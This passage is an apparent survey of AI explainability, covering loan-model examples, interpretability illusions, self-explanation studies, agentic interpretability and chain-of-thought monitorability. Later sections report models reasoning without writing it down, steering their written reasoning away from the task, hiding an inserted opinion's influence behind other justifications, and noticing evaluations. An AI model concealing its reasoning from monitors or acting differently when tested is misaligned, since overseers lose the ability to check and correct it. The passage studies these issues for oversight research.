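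Suzuki and Wang conclude that researchers should give up complete faithfulness and explain only the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for its use. None of these theorems rules that out, but Li proves that no such simplification stays faithful under every distribution of inputs. Each is wrong for some inputs, which may be so rare that nobody notices. For example, the explanation "we refuse anyone who owes more than 5,000" might be wrong for the 2% of a bank's applicants who have high incomes and large debts. If the bank opens branches in richer areas and this group grows to 40% of applicants, the explanation will be wrong far more often, although the model hasn't changed.

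Li infers that a single explanation can work only if the data represent the entire population, which a finite dataset can't guarantee. That is a demanding standard for a bank, which can count the applicants in a group its explanation gets wrong and rewrite the explanation when the group grows, but only if it knows about the group.

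## Whether one fixed explanation can capture context-dependent reasoning

The bank's explanation, "We refuse anyone who owes more than 5,000," became worse when the bank opened new branches, although its model stayed the same. Critics of one-shot explanations think this is normal for complex models, because a fixed explanation gives the model's reasons in one context and those reasons change in the next. The strength of this criticism depends on what "context" means, and people use the word for at least four things.

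### Four kinds of context

The effect of one word can depend on the other words in the prompt. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) describe how Gemma 3, an open language model from Google, explained a 50-line animation script. The script contained a function, randomNum(max, min), that multiplies a random fraction by the first number, rounds down and adds the second. Gemma wrote that randomNum(10, 2) returns values from 2 to 9, but it returns values from 2 to 11. The model made this mistake in 26 of 30 responses, but in only one of 30 after the researchers renamed the parameters "a" and "b". The names "max" and "min" misled the model here, but they would do no harm in a function that returned numbers between a minimum and a maximum.

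A model can also handle the same request differently in different conversations. One model that Karvonen and colleagues studied invented a file name because it was instructed to respond with "NO other text". Without that rule, it pointed out that the file was missing. Chance matters too, since four of Gemma's 30 responses to the original script avoided the mistake. The parameter names explain why the error was common, but not why it appeared in only some responses to the same prompt.

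An AI agent works through a task in many steps, using software tools along the way, and its decision depends on all of those steps. Suppose a bank's agent reads payslips, looks up debts, runs the points-based loan model and writes to the applicant. If it misreads an income of 45,000 as 4,500, the loan model will give someone who owes 10,000 a score of 40 instead of 60 and refuse the loan. The explanation "Your debt was too high for your income" would be faithful to the loan model but would leave out the misread income that caused the refusal.

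What needs explaining also depends on who is asking. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Tim Miller surveyed research on explanation from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science and concluded that people explain by contrast. *Explainable AI* (2017) gives the general form of the question as "Why P rather than Q?", where P is what happened and Q, the foil, is what the questioner expected instead but often leaves unsaid.

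For example, the loan model refuses an applicant who earns 30,000 and owes 10,000. If she asks why it approved her neighbour and not her, when he also earns 30,000 but owes 4,000, the answer is her debt. If she asks the same about a colleague who also owes 10,000 but earns 45,000, the answer is her income. Both answers correctly explain the same decision.

Explanation can be easier when the question is contrastive, asking why one thing happened rather than another. *Explainable AI* cites the philosopher Peter Lipton's point that someone can answer such a question completely without knowing every cause, because only the difference between the two cases matters. *Semantics and explanation* (2020) observes that counterfactual explanations also have this form. But the explainer has to know the foil, the alternative the listener has in mind. Miller also found that people select one or two causes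 out of many and that explanation is a social exchange. According to *A multi-component framework for the analysis and design of explainable artificial intelligence* (2020), this means the explainer needs some idea of what the listener already thinks. A bank that sends a single letter has to guess both the foil and what the recipient thinks.

### The argument against one-shot explanations

The argument runs as follows:

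1. The reasons for a complex model's behaviour vary with the context.
2. A one-shot explanation gives the reasons in one context.
3. People apply it to other contexts.
4. So it leads them to expect the wrong behaviour.

Reasons clearly vary with context, but it is hard to tell how often. Karvonen and colleagues built an automated system that looks for unexpected behaviour in a model's responses to real users' prompts. An AI investigator then edits each prompt in 5 to 15 ways and measures how often the behaviour still occurs. The system produced thousands of explanations like the one about parameter names. Because it searches for odd behaviour, its results don't show what share of ordinary behaviour depends on small details. Some of the causes it found were also quite general. For example, one model replaced a user's data with a sine wave when converting code to MATLAB. It did the same in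 other MATLAB prompts but never with R or JavaScript.

A one-shot explanation may not have to be limited to one context. The loan model's treatment of debt depends on income, but one fixed explanation captures all of that dependence: "If you earn less than 40,000, we subtract 2 points for each thousand of debt, and otherwise we ignore debt." The explanation of Gemma's mistake also applies beyond the case it came from. Other names that suggest a range, such as "upper" and "lower", triggered the error, while neutral ones such as "multiplier" and "offset" suppressed it. A fixed explanation can include conditions, as long as somebody knows them and there are few enough to list.

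### Explanations that fail on new data

Researchers may intend an explanation to hold everywhere when it holds only for the data they used. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) tried to work out what individual neurons in BERT's last layer represent. They ran the model on 624,712 sentences from four collections and read the ten sentences in each collection that activated a neuron most strongly. For neuron 221, the top sentences from Quora were about the meaning of songs, those from a set of Wikipedia passages were about events on particular dates, and those from a collection of novels described characters taking things out of bags and pockets.

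Someone who looked only at the Quora sentences would have labelled this neuron as one for song titles. Bolukbasi and colleagues found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four collections. They attribute this partly to the way BERT places each collection in its own region of the space of possible activity, with similar sentences close together within each region. The sentences furthest along any direction therefore tend to resemble one another, even if the direction represents nothing in particular. Random directions seemed meaningful in 82% of cases and neurons in 80%, compared with 14% for random groups of ten sentences. The annotators may also have read some patterns into the sentences, since they differed greatly in how readily they saw one.

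Some meanings did carry over between collections. Bolukbasi and colleagues took 915 common tokens and checked whether each became steadily more or less frequent as a neuron's activity increased. Within a single collection, 23% to 30% of neuron-token pairs showed such a trend, but only 1.9% showed the same trend in all four collections. That is still far more than chance would produce, so a few fixed descriptions of what these neurons respond to are possible, though most patterns did not hold across all four.

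*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that neurons predicting one specific token may not produce the illusion, because their role doesn't depend on the surrounding text. It checked each neuron on prompts from at least two kinds of text, as Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend. It also acknowledges that researchers could still misinterpret a neuron if it reached its highest activity in only one kind of text.

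The same problem affects explanations of how a model does a task. Researchers often simplify a network before studying it, for instance by keeping only the few directions along which its activity varies most. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested whether simplified versions behave like the original on unfamiliar inputs. They trained small transformers to match brackets, as in ([]{}), with 20 types of bracket nested up to ten deep. They then reduced the numbers that control one layer's attention to as few as four dimensions.

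On familiar arrangements of brackets, the simplified model made the same predictions as the original almost 100% of the time. On new arrangements, the original still matched brackets almost perfectly, but the simplified model often disagreed with it, so someone who relied on the simplification would have underestimated the original. Another simplification made each token attend only to its highest-scoring token. This version agreed closely with the original until the brackets were nested more deeply than in training, where it did slightly better, so someone who relied on it would have overestimated the original.

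A simplification keeps whatever varies most in the data used to build it, so it can discard a distinction the model needs elsewhere. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) shows this with a small network trained to detect an easy feature and a hard one. When the researchers kept only the two main directions of its activity, the network still identified the easy feature perfectly, but its accuracy on the hard feature stayed at chance until they kept at least four.

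These were tiny models on artificial tasks, but Friedman and colleagues found similar gaps in larger models trained on Java code and tested on JavaScript, PHP and Go. The gaps seemed largest where the model had to use a particular feature in a precise, context-dependent way, and smaller where several nearby clues pointed to the same prediction. This supports the critics, since the simplified accounts did worst on context-dependent reasoning.

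### Predicting the answer to a related question

Whether people apply explanations to other contexts, and go wrong as a result, is something experimenters can measure. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) gave people a language model's answer and explanation and asked what it would answer to related questions. For each explanation they calculated

precision = (1/|C|) Σ 1[h(x′) = o(x′)]

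Here C is the set of related questions that people could answer from the explanation, h(x′) is the answer they inferred for the question x′, and o(x′) is the model's actual answer. The bracket equals 1 when the two answers match and 0 otherwise, so precision is the share of correct inferences.

GPT-4 once answered that it is hard to get a BLT (a bacon sandwich) in Casablanca, explaining that most people in Morocco are Muslim and pork is not common there. A reader would expect it to say that pork belly is also hard to find in Casablanca, but GPT-4 said it isn't. On a set of yes/no general-knowledge questions, predictions based on a model's explanations matched its answers about 80% of the time on average, where guessing would give 50%.

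Precision had almost no relation to how plausible people found an explanation (correlation 0.012), so readers can't pick out misleading explanations by how sensible they sound. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) found something similar when a language model predicted another model's answers. Rewriting explanations in more fluent language didn't necessarily make them more useful, and the most useful scores were those that identified the most influential sentence.

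People also disagree about which other questions an explanation applies to. One model's explanation for why a monkey would not outlive a human was that monkeys live for about 20 years and humans for about 80. Some annotators thought this meant the model would also compare lifespans to answer "Can turtles outlive sharks?" Others thought the explanation didn't show how the model would answer that question, because it didn't mention turtles or sharks.

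Chen and colleagues didn't measure how well people predict the model without an explanation. Hong and Roth (2026) did so for GPT-4 in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, where 28 volunteers predicted its answers to follow-up questions before and after seeing its explanation. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. That is about 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which could easily be chance.

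The volunteers' written reasons suggest why the gain was so small. Explanations helped when they gave a criterion that also applied to the follow-up question. They added little when the follow-up was so similar to the original question that volunteers already assumed GPT-4 would answer the same way. Some volunteers changed a correct prediction to a wrong one because of a persuasive but irrelevant detail. One volunteer used an explanation comparing mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs to infer how GPT-4 would judge police officers.

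Language models benefited much more from the same kind of explanations than the volunteers did. In Hong and Roth's experiments, explanations raised a weaker model's accuracy at predicting the answers by about 31 percentage points on average and a stronger model's by about 15. They also made these models less likely to assume that the original answer would carry over, especially when that answer was wrong. This matters for the argument against one-shot explanations because people who see only an answer still extrapolate from it. But the language models' predictions matched the volunteers' only about 60% of the time, so experiments with AI predictors may overstate how much explanations help people.

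*A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, which found that self-explanations help prediction, relied on AI predictors. It tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases, such as two patients who differed in at most two features, and measured

gain = (A_with − A_without) / (1 − A_without)

where each A is the predictors' accuracy with or without the explanation. If an explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 80%, it has delivered a third of the possible improvement. The gains ranged from 11% to 37% across models. They also depended on the subject, averaging 43% for diabetes cases but only 6% for moral dilemmas. Between 5% and 15% of explanations were so misleading that all five predictors got the second case wrong.

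Randomness in the model's answers limits how well any explanation could do on this test. For one model, Qwen3-32B, a predictor that always chose the most likely answer could have achieved a gain of only 78%. The explanations achieved 36%, so most of the shortfall from 100% had other causes.

The study also replaced each explanation with one written by a different model that had given the same answer. The gain fell by only 2 to 4 percentage points. The researchers take this drop as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. Its small size also suggests that most of an explanation's predictive value comes from describing how a sensible model would approach such a case, which another model can do almost as well.

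Karvonen and colleagues tested whether tools that read a model's internal activity do any better. Claude Opus 4.8 had to predict whether an edit to a prompt would change another model's behaviour. In some trials it could also consult a sparse autoencoder or one of two tools that describe activity in words. None of the three tools improved its predictions. Their output usually mentioned both the detail the edit would change and the behaviour, but hardly ever the connection between them. One tool's descriptions included an explicit causal statement for only 0.6% of the edits that did change the behaviour.

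The same kinds of tools had helped investigators find quirks that researchers had deliberately trained into models. Those quirks are easier to spot because they show up as activity unrelated to the prompt. When the cause is an ordinary feature of the prompt, a description of what is active leaves out how one thing depends on another. Tools that trace connections inside the model might do better. Karvonen and colleagues excluded methods that intervene on the model because this comes close to running the edited prompt and reading off the answer.

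In these tests, a fixed explanation was more likely to improve a prediction about another case than to worsen it. The argument against one-shot explanations is therefore too strong if it means that they generally mislead. Hong and Roth's results support the weaker claim that explanations make people much more confident but not much more accurate.

### Stating where an explanation applies

Someone defending local explanations could reply that each one applies only to the context it was given for. "Your debt lowered your score by 20 points" is true of the applicant who earns 30,000 and owes 10,000. If she wrongly assumes that it will still be true after a large pay rise, the explanation of her current score is still correct.

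This is correct, but she asked for an explanation because she wants to apply again, and her next application will be a different input. An explanation that gives her no basis for predicting the result for any other input is uninformative in Günther and colleagues' sense. A better defence is to state the explanation's scope: "While you earn less than 40,000, each thousand of debt lowers your score by 2 points." This explanation is fixed and concerns her case, and she can safely use it anywhere within its stated limits.

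An explanation has to be precise about when it applies. In Hong and Roth's study, a volunteer read that a dealer could buy a Boeing 737-800 "if all conditions align". When one of the conditions changed, the volunteer couldn't predict whether GPT-4 would still answer that the dealer could buy the plane.

The stated scope of an explanation also has to be correct, which is harder to achieve for complex models. If Friedman and colleagues had tested their four-dimensional account of the bracket model only on familiar arrangements, they could have written in good faith that it applied to any brackets nested up to ten deep. It would have failed on new arrangements within that limit. People usually discover the limits of an explanation of a language model by applying it beyond them, whereas anyone can find the loan model's boundary at 40,000 by reading its rule.

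### Decisions made over many steps

The scope of an explanation is even harder to state when the system is an agent. In *Interpreting Agentic Systems*, Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) argue that existing methods explain single steps, while an agent's failures develop across steps. An error in reading the input at step t may limit the agent's reasoning at step t + 2, affect which tool it picks at t + 4 and cause a visible failure only at t + 7. An explanation of the choice at t + 7 can be completely faithful to that choice and still leave out the error at step t.

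Collecting an explanation for every step doesn't solve the problem, because the explanations aren't comparable. A saliency map scores pixels, attention weights score tokens, and a log lists actions. Even together, they don't show whether the misread payslip mattered more than the choice of tool. Agents may also keep notes from earlier tasks, and few explanation tools show which notes an agent used or ignored. If the bank's system handles many applicants at once, an investigator has to work out which records belong to the failed case.

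Zhu and colleagues also argue that Shapley values can't divide credit among an agent's parts. Calculating them requires measuring how well every subset of parts would do on its own, but a planner with no input to plan from has no meaningful performance.

One could treat every incomplete set of an agent's parts as a failure and give it a value of 0. If an agent needs all three of its parts to succeed, only the full set has a value of 1. If the parts are added in random order, the last one raises the value from 0 to 1, and each part is last a third of the time. Every part of any such agent therefore gets ⅓, regardless of what the part does.

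A more useful test is to rerun the task with one step corrected. If the bank enters the right income and the agent then approves the loan, the misreading was a cause of the refusal. This is the contrastive question again, with the correct payslip as the foil. The test works less well when the agent's choices vary by chance, because it then takes many reruns, or when the agent's actions have changed something outside the computer.

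A fixed report could describe the misreading well once somebody had found it. Zhu and colleagues argue from how agents are built rather than from experiments, and their argument mainly shows that explaining one step does not adequately explain the whole task. The difficulty is finding the step that mattered, and it remains even when the user can question the explanation.

### Explanation as a conversation

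If a single explanation can't cover what different people want to know, an obvious remedy is to let them ask questions. *Interpretability in the Era of Large Language Models* cites interviews in which decision-makers, including doctors and policymakers, strongly preferred interactive explanations, especially conversations in ordinary language. Users can ask a chatbot "Why didn't you answer with (A)?" and so name the alternative they have in mind, which the designer of a fixed explanation would have to guess. The same paper warns that the chatbot's reply may have no basis in what the model did.

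One early system reduces that risk by separating the conversation from the explanation. Slack, Krishna and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel*, built it for people who find explanation methods hard to choose between and interpret. It has three components:

- a dialogue engine that interprets the user's questions and generates responses
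- an execution component that constructs the explanations used in those responses
- a conversational interface

In an evaluation of TalkToModel, 73% of healthcare workers agreed that they would use it over existing systems to understand a model that predicts disease, and 85% of machine-learning professionals agreed that it was easier to use. These figures measure preference and ease of use. They are weak evidence that users understood the model better, since Hong and Roth found that people became more confident without becoming much more accurate. A conversational system also has the faults of the explanation methods it uses, so presenting a Shapley value in a chat instead of a letter doesn't remove its limits.

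A loan applicant who gets two truthful counterfactual letters may do half of what each suggests and be refused again. A conversation with the bank could help her avoid this. If she described her plan first, the bank could run the model on it and warn her that it would fail. That answer would be reliable because it comes from the model's output for the exact context she asked about, but she has to think of the question.

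In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) propose agentic interpretability, in which a language model takes the initiative in explaining itself over many turns. The model tracks what the user knows and misunderstands, and uses this to decide what to explain next. The user in turn comes to understand the model better. For example, a chess system that had found a strategy unknown to human players could work out what a grandmaster already understands and set puzzles slightly beyond that. Kim and colleagues present such cases as hypothetical and don't report an experiment.

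Kim and colleagues accept that models often can't identify the reasons for their own behavior, which is a problem for the proposal. They compare models to native speakers, who can form fluent sentences without being able to teach the rules. They suggest that the user and the model discover the reasons together, with the user proposing hypothetical inputs and the model showing what it would do.

Training may help models predict their own behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues used the results of their prompt edits to train two models, each to predict whether an edit would change its own behaviour. Both improved substantially, including on kinds of prompt they hadn't trained on, and came close to Claude Opus 4.8's accuracy at the same task. But a different model trained on the same data predicted just as well, so the skill didn't seem to come from introspection. Training models to write open-ended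 explanations worked less well. The explanations helped weaker predictors but misled stronger ones, because they included confident, specific predictions that were often wrong.

An uncooperative model poses a more serious problem because it could use what it has learned about the user to mislead them more effectively. Kim and colleagues replied in 2025 that most advanced models did not consistently show severe, overt deception, so people should learn from them while this remains the case. They concede that their approach would be unsuitable for a successfully deceptive model, and they recommend inspecting the model's internals directly for high-stakes uses. They also suggest questioning a model while researchers alter its internal activity. A deceptive model would then have to keep its answers consistent with changes that the researchers can see. This might catch some deception, but it relies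 on the inspection methods to reveal when the answers are false.

Conversations also leave no common record. Two experts can argue about the same saliency map, but each would have a different conversation with the model. Kim and colleagues propose that the model write a summary at the end, but for anyone who wasn't there, the summary is another one-shot explanation. It would be more useful if it listed the inputs the user asked about and the model's outputs, because other people could then rerun those inputs.

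Zhu and colleagues object that the result of a conversation depends on the path it takes. If a user's questions are part of the method, asking them in a different order may lead to a different understanding, and researchers can't easily repeat the experiment or isolate what made the difference. Kim and colleagues raise this problem themselves and suggest using language models in place of human users for quick tests, then judging the final result by whether people can predict the model's behavior or do their task better.

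The evidence on such stand-ins is mixed. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with people about what an explanation logically implies almost as well as people agreed with one another. In Hong and Roth's study, which asked for predictions instead, a language model matched people's guesses about GPT-4's answers only about 60% of the time. A conversation involves both prediction and choosing what to ask next, so stand-ins would need checking against real users.

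Some dependence on the earlier questions in a conversation is harmless. Two applicants who ask different questions about the same kind of loan refusal should get different explanations, one about debt and the other about income. But if both then ask what the bank would decide for someone with an income of 45,000 and a debt of 10,000, the answer to both should be that it would approve the loan. The bank can check that answer by running the model.

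## Whether explanation gets harder as models become more capable

Whether explanation gets harder as models become more capable depends on the method and on what "more capable" means. Running a model on a changed input, for example, works as well on the most capable systems as on a loan model with two features. A model can become more capable by computing a more complicated function, by handling longer inputs and tasks, by reasoning further before it writes anything, or by using concepts that people don't have.

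### More complicated functions

Complexity makes some explanation methods less informative. Günther and colleagues proved that gradients and SHAP scores are uninformative if the model could be irregular enough, although the nearest counterfactual is still informative. Suzuki and Wang's bound implies that a completely faithful explanation gets longer as a model memorises more facts.

A more capable model doesn't always compute a more complicated function. Suppose two models add numbers below 100. One has memorised the answers, so a full description of what it does is a table of 10,000 sums. The other has learned to add digit by digit and carry, which takes a few sentences to describe. The second model can also add longer numbers, so it is both more capable and easier to explain.

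Mistakes can also be harder to explain than correct answers. Gemma 3 misread the function randomNum(max, min) because of its parameter names, so an accurate explanation of how Gemma reads such functions has to list the names that mislead it. The explanation wouldn't need that list if the model always read the code correctly.

Models still get more complicated overall, because they do more things. How much this matters depends on who needs the explanation. An applicant who wants to know why a bank refused her loan needs to know how the model treats applications like hers, which may get simpler as the model improves. An auditor who wants to rule out bad behaviour everywhere has to check everything the model can do, and that keeps growing. The evidence from research on neurons is also mixed. Cammarata found tidier neurons in a modernised image classifier, while inneratom-ai counted hundreds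 of thousands of neurons involved in processing a single token in a larger language model.

### Longer inputs and tasks

A loan form may have 20 fields, but a coding agent can read hundreds of files in one task. Feature attribution is hard to use on inputs this large. Scoring each of a million tokens would fill 25,000 pages at 40 scores to a page. Scoring whole files instead gives a readable list but doesn't show which line of a file mattered.

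Counterfactual explanations stay short however long the task is, but finding them gets more expensive as tasks get longer. An agent's choices vary by chance, so an investigator has to test each edit several times. If the task takes eight hours, trying ten edits with 20 runs each takes 1,600 hours of running time. The runs can happen in parallel, so cost is a bigger obstacle than delay.

A model's written reasoning can be more informative on long tasks, because the model has to record intermediate results. Much of the evidence on this concerns monitorability, which the *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines as how well people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. Monitoring is easier than explaining, because a monitor may only have to decide whether the model cheated.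 Reasoning with too little detail for a monitor is therefore unlikely to support a full explanation.

*Monitoring Monitorability*, which introduced a set of tests that OpenAI now uses, found that longer chains of thought are typically easier to monitor. It also found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can match the capability of a larger model that reasons briefly, and is easier to monitor, though it uses more computation overall. A developer can therefore choose a model that is easier to monitor without giving up capability.

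The same work gives some reason to expect that tools for reading models will improve as well. A weak monitor judged a stronger agent more accurately when it had more computation at inference time, and the extra computation helped more when the monitor could read the agent's reasoning. Asking the agent follow-up questions also helped. The claim that explanation gets harder depends on methods not keeping up with models, and these results count against that, at least for written reasoning.

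Long reasoning is only useful if someone can follow it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes AISI's assessment of the raw reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, which was released in September 2026. AISI could generally understand the text, but it was more compressed than the reasoning of two earlier models and contained more phrases with no clear meaning, though some would probably make sense with more context. Outsiders who rely on OpenAI's summaries of the reasoning may see even less, because up to 80% of the summaries were missing on long cybersecurity tasks in AISI's tests. OpenAI could fix this access problem without better explanation methods.

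### Reasoning without writing it down

The usefulness of written reasoning depends on models continuing to need it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by researchers from several AI companies and research groups, warned that this usefulness might be fragile. In May 2026, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues drew on 25 expert interviews in *Loss of Oversight* to assess how oversight was likely to change. By December, AISI had results from its own pre-release model tests. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

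One of these properties is a model's need to write out its working to solve hard problems. AISI measures this by giving the model mathematics competition problems and allowing no written working. It estimates how long each problem would take a strong student, then finds the student time at which the model solves half the problems.

Models also have little control over their written reasoning. OpenAI tests this by giving them an exam question and an instruction about their reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding certain words. In one example, Astra had to name the official known as the "masked man on the white horse" but was told to think about anything else. It wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and still gave the right answer. Astra could do this because the question needed only recall, but the text doesn't explain the answer.

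The results for Astra and two earlier OpenAI models show how quickly both properties changed:

| Measure | Tester | GPT-5.5 Thinking | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty of mathematics solved without written working | AISI | – | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
| Instructions followed in reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens | OpenAI | 1.7% | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Instructions followed in AISI's own test | AISI | – | 48% | 93% |

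The size of the jump in mathematics is uncertain. AISI warned that its figure for Astra might be too high if the model had seen some of the problems in training. A Chinese news report on the December findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), gives about 40 minutes for Astra and 6 for the best earlier model. The rise is roughly ninefold by AISI's figures and sevenfold by the news report's, so the conclusion holds with either pair.

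Models' control over their written reasoning still fades over long stretches, and 凤凰网科技 reports that even recent models struggle to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. The tests measure what models do when instructed to control their reasoning, and AISI has no figures for how often they do so in ordinary use.

### Why unwritten reasoning is growing

OpenAI traced part of the growth in unwritten reasoning to pretraining, the stage at which a model learns to predict text. The usual measure of progress in pretraining is perplexity:

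perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁))

Here p is the probability the model assigns to each token xᵢ, given the tokens before it, and N is the number of tokens. A perplexity of 10 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens each time. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models with lower perplexity after pretraining tended to be better at reasoning without writing it out. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026), draganover collects further evidence for this link and asks all the leading laboratories to publish their own figures.

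A plausible reason is that the model can't write out intermediate steps during pretraining. If a document contains "36 + 59 = 95", training rewards the model for predicting 95 right after the equals sign. It can get better at this only by doing more of the addition inside its layers.

This is the best evidence that capability itself makes one kind of explanation harder. Developers lower perplexity because doing so makes models better at almost everything, and it also seems to improve their unwritten reasoning. Some architectural changes have a similar effect. draganover cites a press report that Astra is a looped transformer, which passes activity through the same layers several times and so allows more steps of reasoning before each token.

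Models' control over their written reasoning seems to grow mainly in the later stages of training. OpenAI found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can both increase it. This is a change from March 2026, when OpenAI reported that control fell quickly with further training after pretraining and that larger models had only slightly more of it. In Astra, control rose during reinforcement learning. An accidental penalty on the reasoning, like the one in Google's Gemini run, is an unlikely cause, because OpenAI is fairly confident that its training put no significant direct pressure on Astra's written reasoning. The company is still investigating the cause.

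OpenAI concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they scale, but calls unwritten reasoning and control imperfect proxies for monitorability. A model that can solve a problem without writing out its reasoning may still write it out, so we need more direct tests to find out how much it reveals in practice.

### What Astra's reasoning reveals in ordinary use

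OpenAI ran such tests without asking Astra to hide anything. A second model, the monitor, read Astra's reasoning and answered a question about it, such as whether a hint in the prompt had influenced the answer. The score combines the monitor's accuracy when the correct answer is yes with its accuracy when the correct answer is no, so a monitor can't do well by always answering yes.

Astra's reasoning scored lower than its predecessor's at most lengths, mainly because Astra wrote less reasoning and skipped it more often. The gap narrowed when both models reasoned at length, but remained in a few tests, including one in which the experimenters inserted a patient's opinion into health questions. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but Astra justified them in its reasoning on what looked like independent grounds, much as the Hohokam answer left out the professor.

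In the same health test, however, Astra's final answers acknowledged the opinion more often than its predecessor's did. A patient who read only the answer was therefore better informed about what had influenced it, even though a developer who read only the reasoning was worse informed. Self-explanations can evidently become more informative from one model to the next while chains of thought become less so.

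Other methods are less exposed to this trend. Reasoning that a model doesn't write down still happens in its internal activity, so probes, lenses and circuits can in principle reach it, though they must untangle more steps between one token and the next. Counterfactuals are unaffected because they don't depend on how the model worked out its answer. Models also still can't do many tasks without writing out their reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports no evidence that Astra conceals reasoning inside unrelated text, so the hardest tasks should still leave a readable record.

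Awareness of being tested could affect every kind of explanation. According to 凤凰网科技, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of the runs of one pre-release test. This figure doesn't mean that the model changed its behaviour in those runs. But if a model behaves differently when it suspects a test, a feature score or circuit obtained during the test may be faithful to the model's behaviour there and misleading about what it does for customers. To avoid this, researchers would have to make the test indistinguishable from ordinary use, which is harder to do with a more capable model.

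### Building the explanation into training

The developers of all these models trained them for ability and looked for explanations afterwards. Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs instead trained language models with interpretability as one of the goals and measured the effects of using more computation.

The researchers first needed text with labelled concepts, which didn't exist at the scale of a language model's training data. Their system, Atlas, extracted hundreds of millions of free-form tags from documents and merged them into more than 33,000 concepts. They then trained an annotator that labelled over a trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and academic writing.

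The model uses these labels in a concept module, which sits between the transformer's last layer and the step that scores each possible next token. The module divides the activity into labelled concepts, a part that the model learns without labels, and a residual for whatever is left. In simplified form, the score for a token y is

ℓ_y = Σₖ cₖ(eₖ · W_y) + u · W_y + r · W_y

where cₖ is the strength of concept k, eₖ is the direction that represents it, u is the unlabelled part, r is the residual, and W_y is the list of weights that turns activity into a score for y. Suppose "refused" gets a score of 5 as the next word in a bank's letter, and a concept for debt contributes 3 of those points. Removing that concept at this step lowers the score to exactly 2. A sparse autoencoder can support only an approximate version of this calculation, because its features don't fully reconstruct the activity.

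The explanation is exact only for the last step. The layers that determine how strongly debt is present are still a transformer, whose internal quantities are unnamed. A developer can learn from the module that debt contributed 3 points to the word "refused", but not how the model determined that debt was relevant.

To measure the cost, Madsen and colleagues trained models of two designs, with and without the module, over a thousandfold range of computation. One design writes a token at a time, like most language models, and the other is a diffusion model, which learns to fill in masked tokens. They also tracked four measures of interpretability:

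- how accurately the model predicts which concepts a text contains
- how cleanly it keeps labelled and unlabelled content apart
- how much of its prediction passes through concepts instead of the residual
- how closely its concept directions match their human labels

All four improved with computation in both designs. The module's drawback was a small, fixed shift in the exponents of the scaling laws, which describe how the best use of computation changes as the budget grows. The module made up 4% of the weights in the model with 8 billion weights, and its share would fall below 1% in the largest models if the design stayed the same.

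These results are good evidence against the view that models must become less interpretable as they become more capable. They don't yet establish that the loss in capability from making a model interpretable stays small at the frontier. Even a fixed shift in a scaling exponent has a larger effect as computation increases. For example, a shift of 0.01 would change the quantity it governs by about 7% over a thousandfold increase in computation and by about 15% over a millionfold increase. The largest model in the study, Steerling-8B, has 8 billion weights, and DeepSeek-R1 has more than 80 times as many.

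The measures are also Guide Labs' own, and the company sells the idea that interpretability can be built in. A more capable language model should be better at recognising that a text is about tax law, so rising accuracy on concepts may partly reflect greater capability rather than better interpretability. None of the four measures tests whether people can predict the model's behaviour more accurately, which is why most people want an explanation. An independent team could settle some of this by giving volunteers the concept scores from small and large models and comparing how accurately they predict each model's behaviour.

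Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models, which had used 2 to 16 times as much computation. That gap is a poor estimate of how much interpretability reduces performance, because the models also differed in design and amount of training. The paired models in the scaling study are a fairer comparison. Steerling-8B is more useful as a test of the trends. Fits to the smaller models predicted its loss to within 0.11 nats (about 12% in perplexity) and closely predicted three of the four interpretability measures.

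The results suggest that developers could avoid some of the difficulty by training models differently. They are less helpful for post-hoc explanation, because a bank or a regulator with an ordinary model can't add the module's guarantees after training.

### Concepts that people don't have

Atlas draws its concepts from documents that people have already written. If a model discovers something new, the module has no label for it and puts it in the unlabelled part or the residual. Any method that explains in human terms has the same weakness, including self-explanations and the labels on sparse autoencoder features. A counterfactual avoids this weakness but doesn't provide understanding. For example, a chess player can verify that moving one pawn changes the machine's choice without knowing why.

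Kim and colleagues' machine that teaches grandmasters its own strategies was hypothetical, but an earlier experiment had tried something close to it. AlphaZero, a program from DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself and never studied human games. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for concepts in its internal activity that people might not know:

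1. They compared the activity z⁺ along a line of play that AlphaZero preferred with the activity z⁻ along a worse line, and searched for a direction v that separated them, so that v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ across many examples.
2. They used positions that strongly expressed this direction to teach an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero, and kept the concept only if the student then chose better moves in new positions of the same kind.
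3. They compared the remaining concepts with activity from human games and from AlphaZero's own, and kept those that the machine's games accounted for better.

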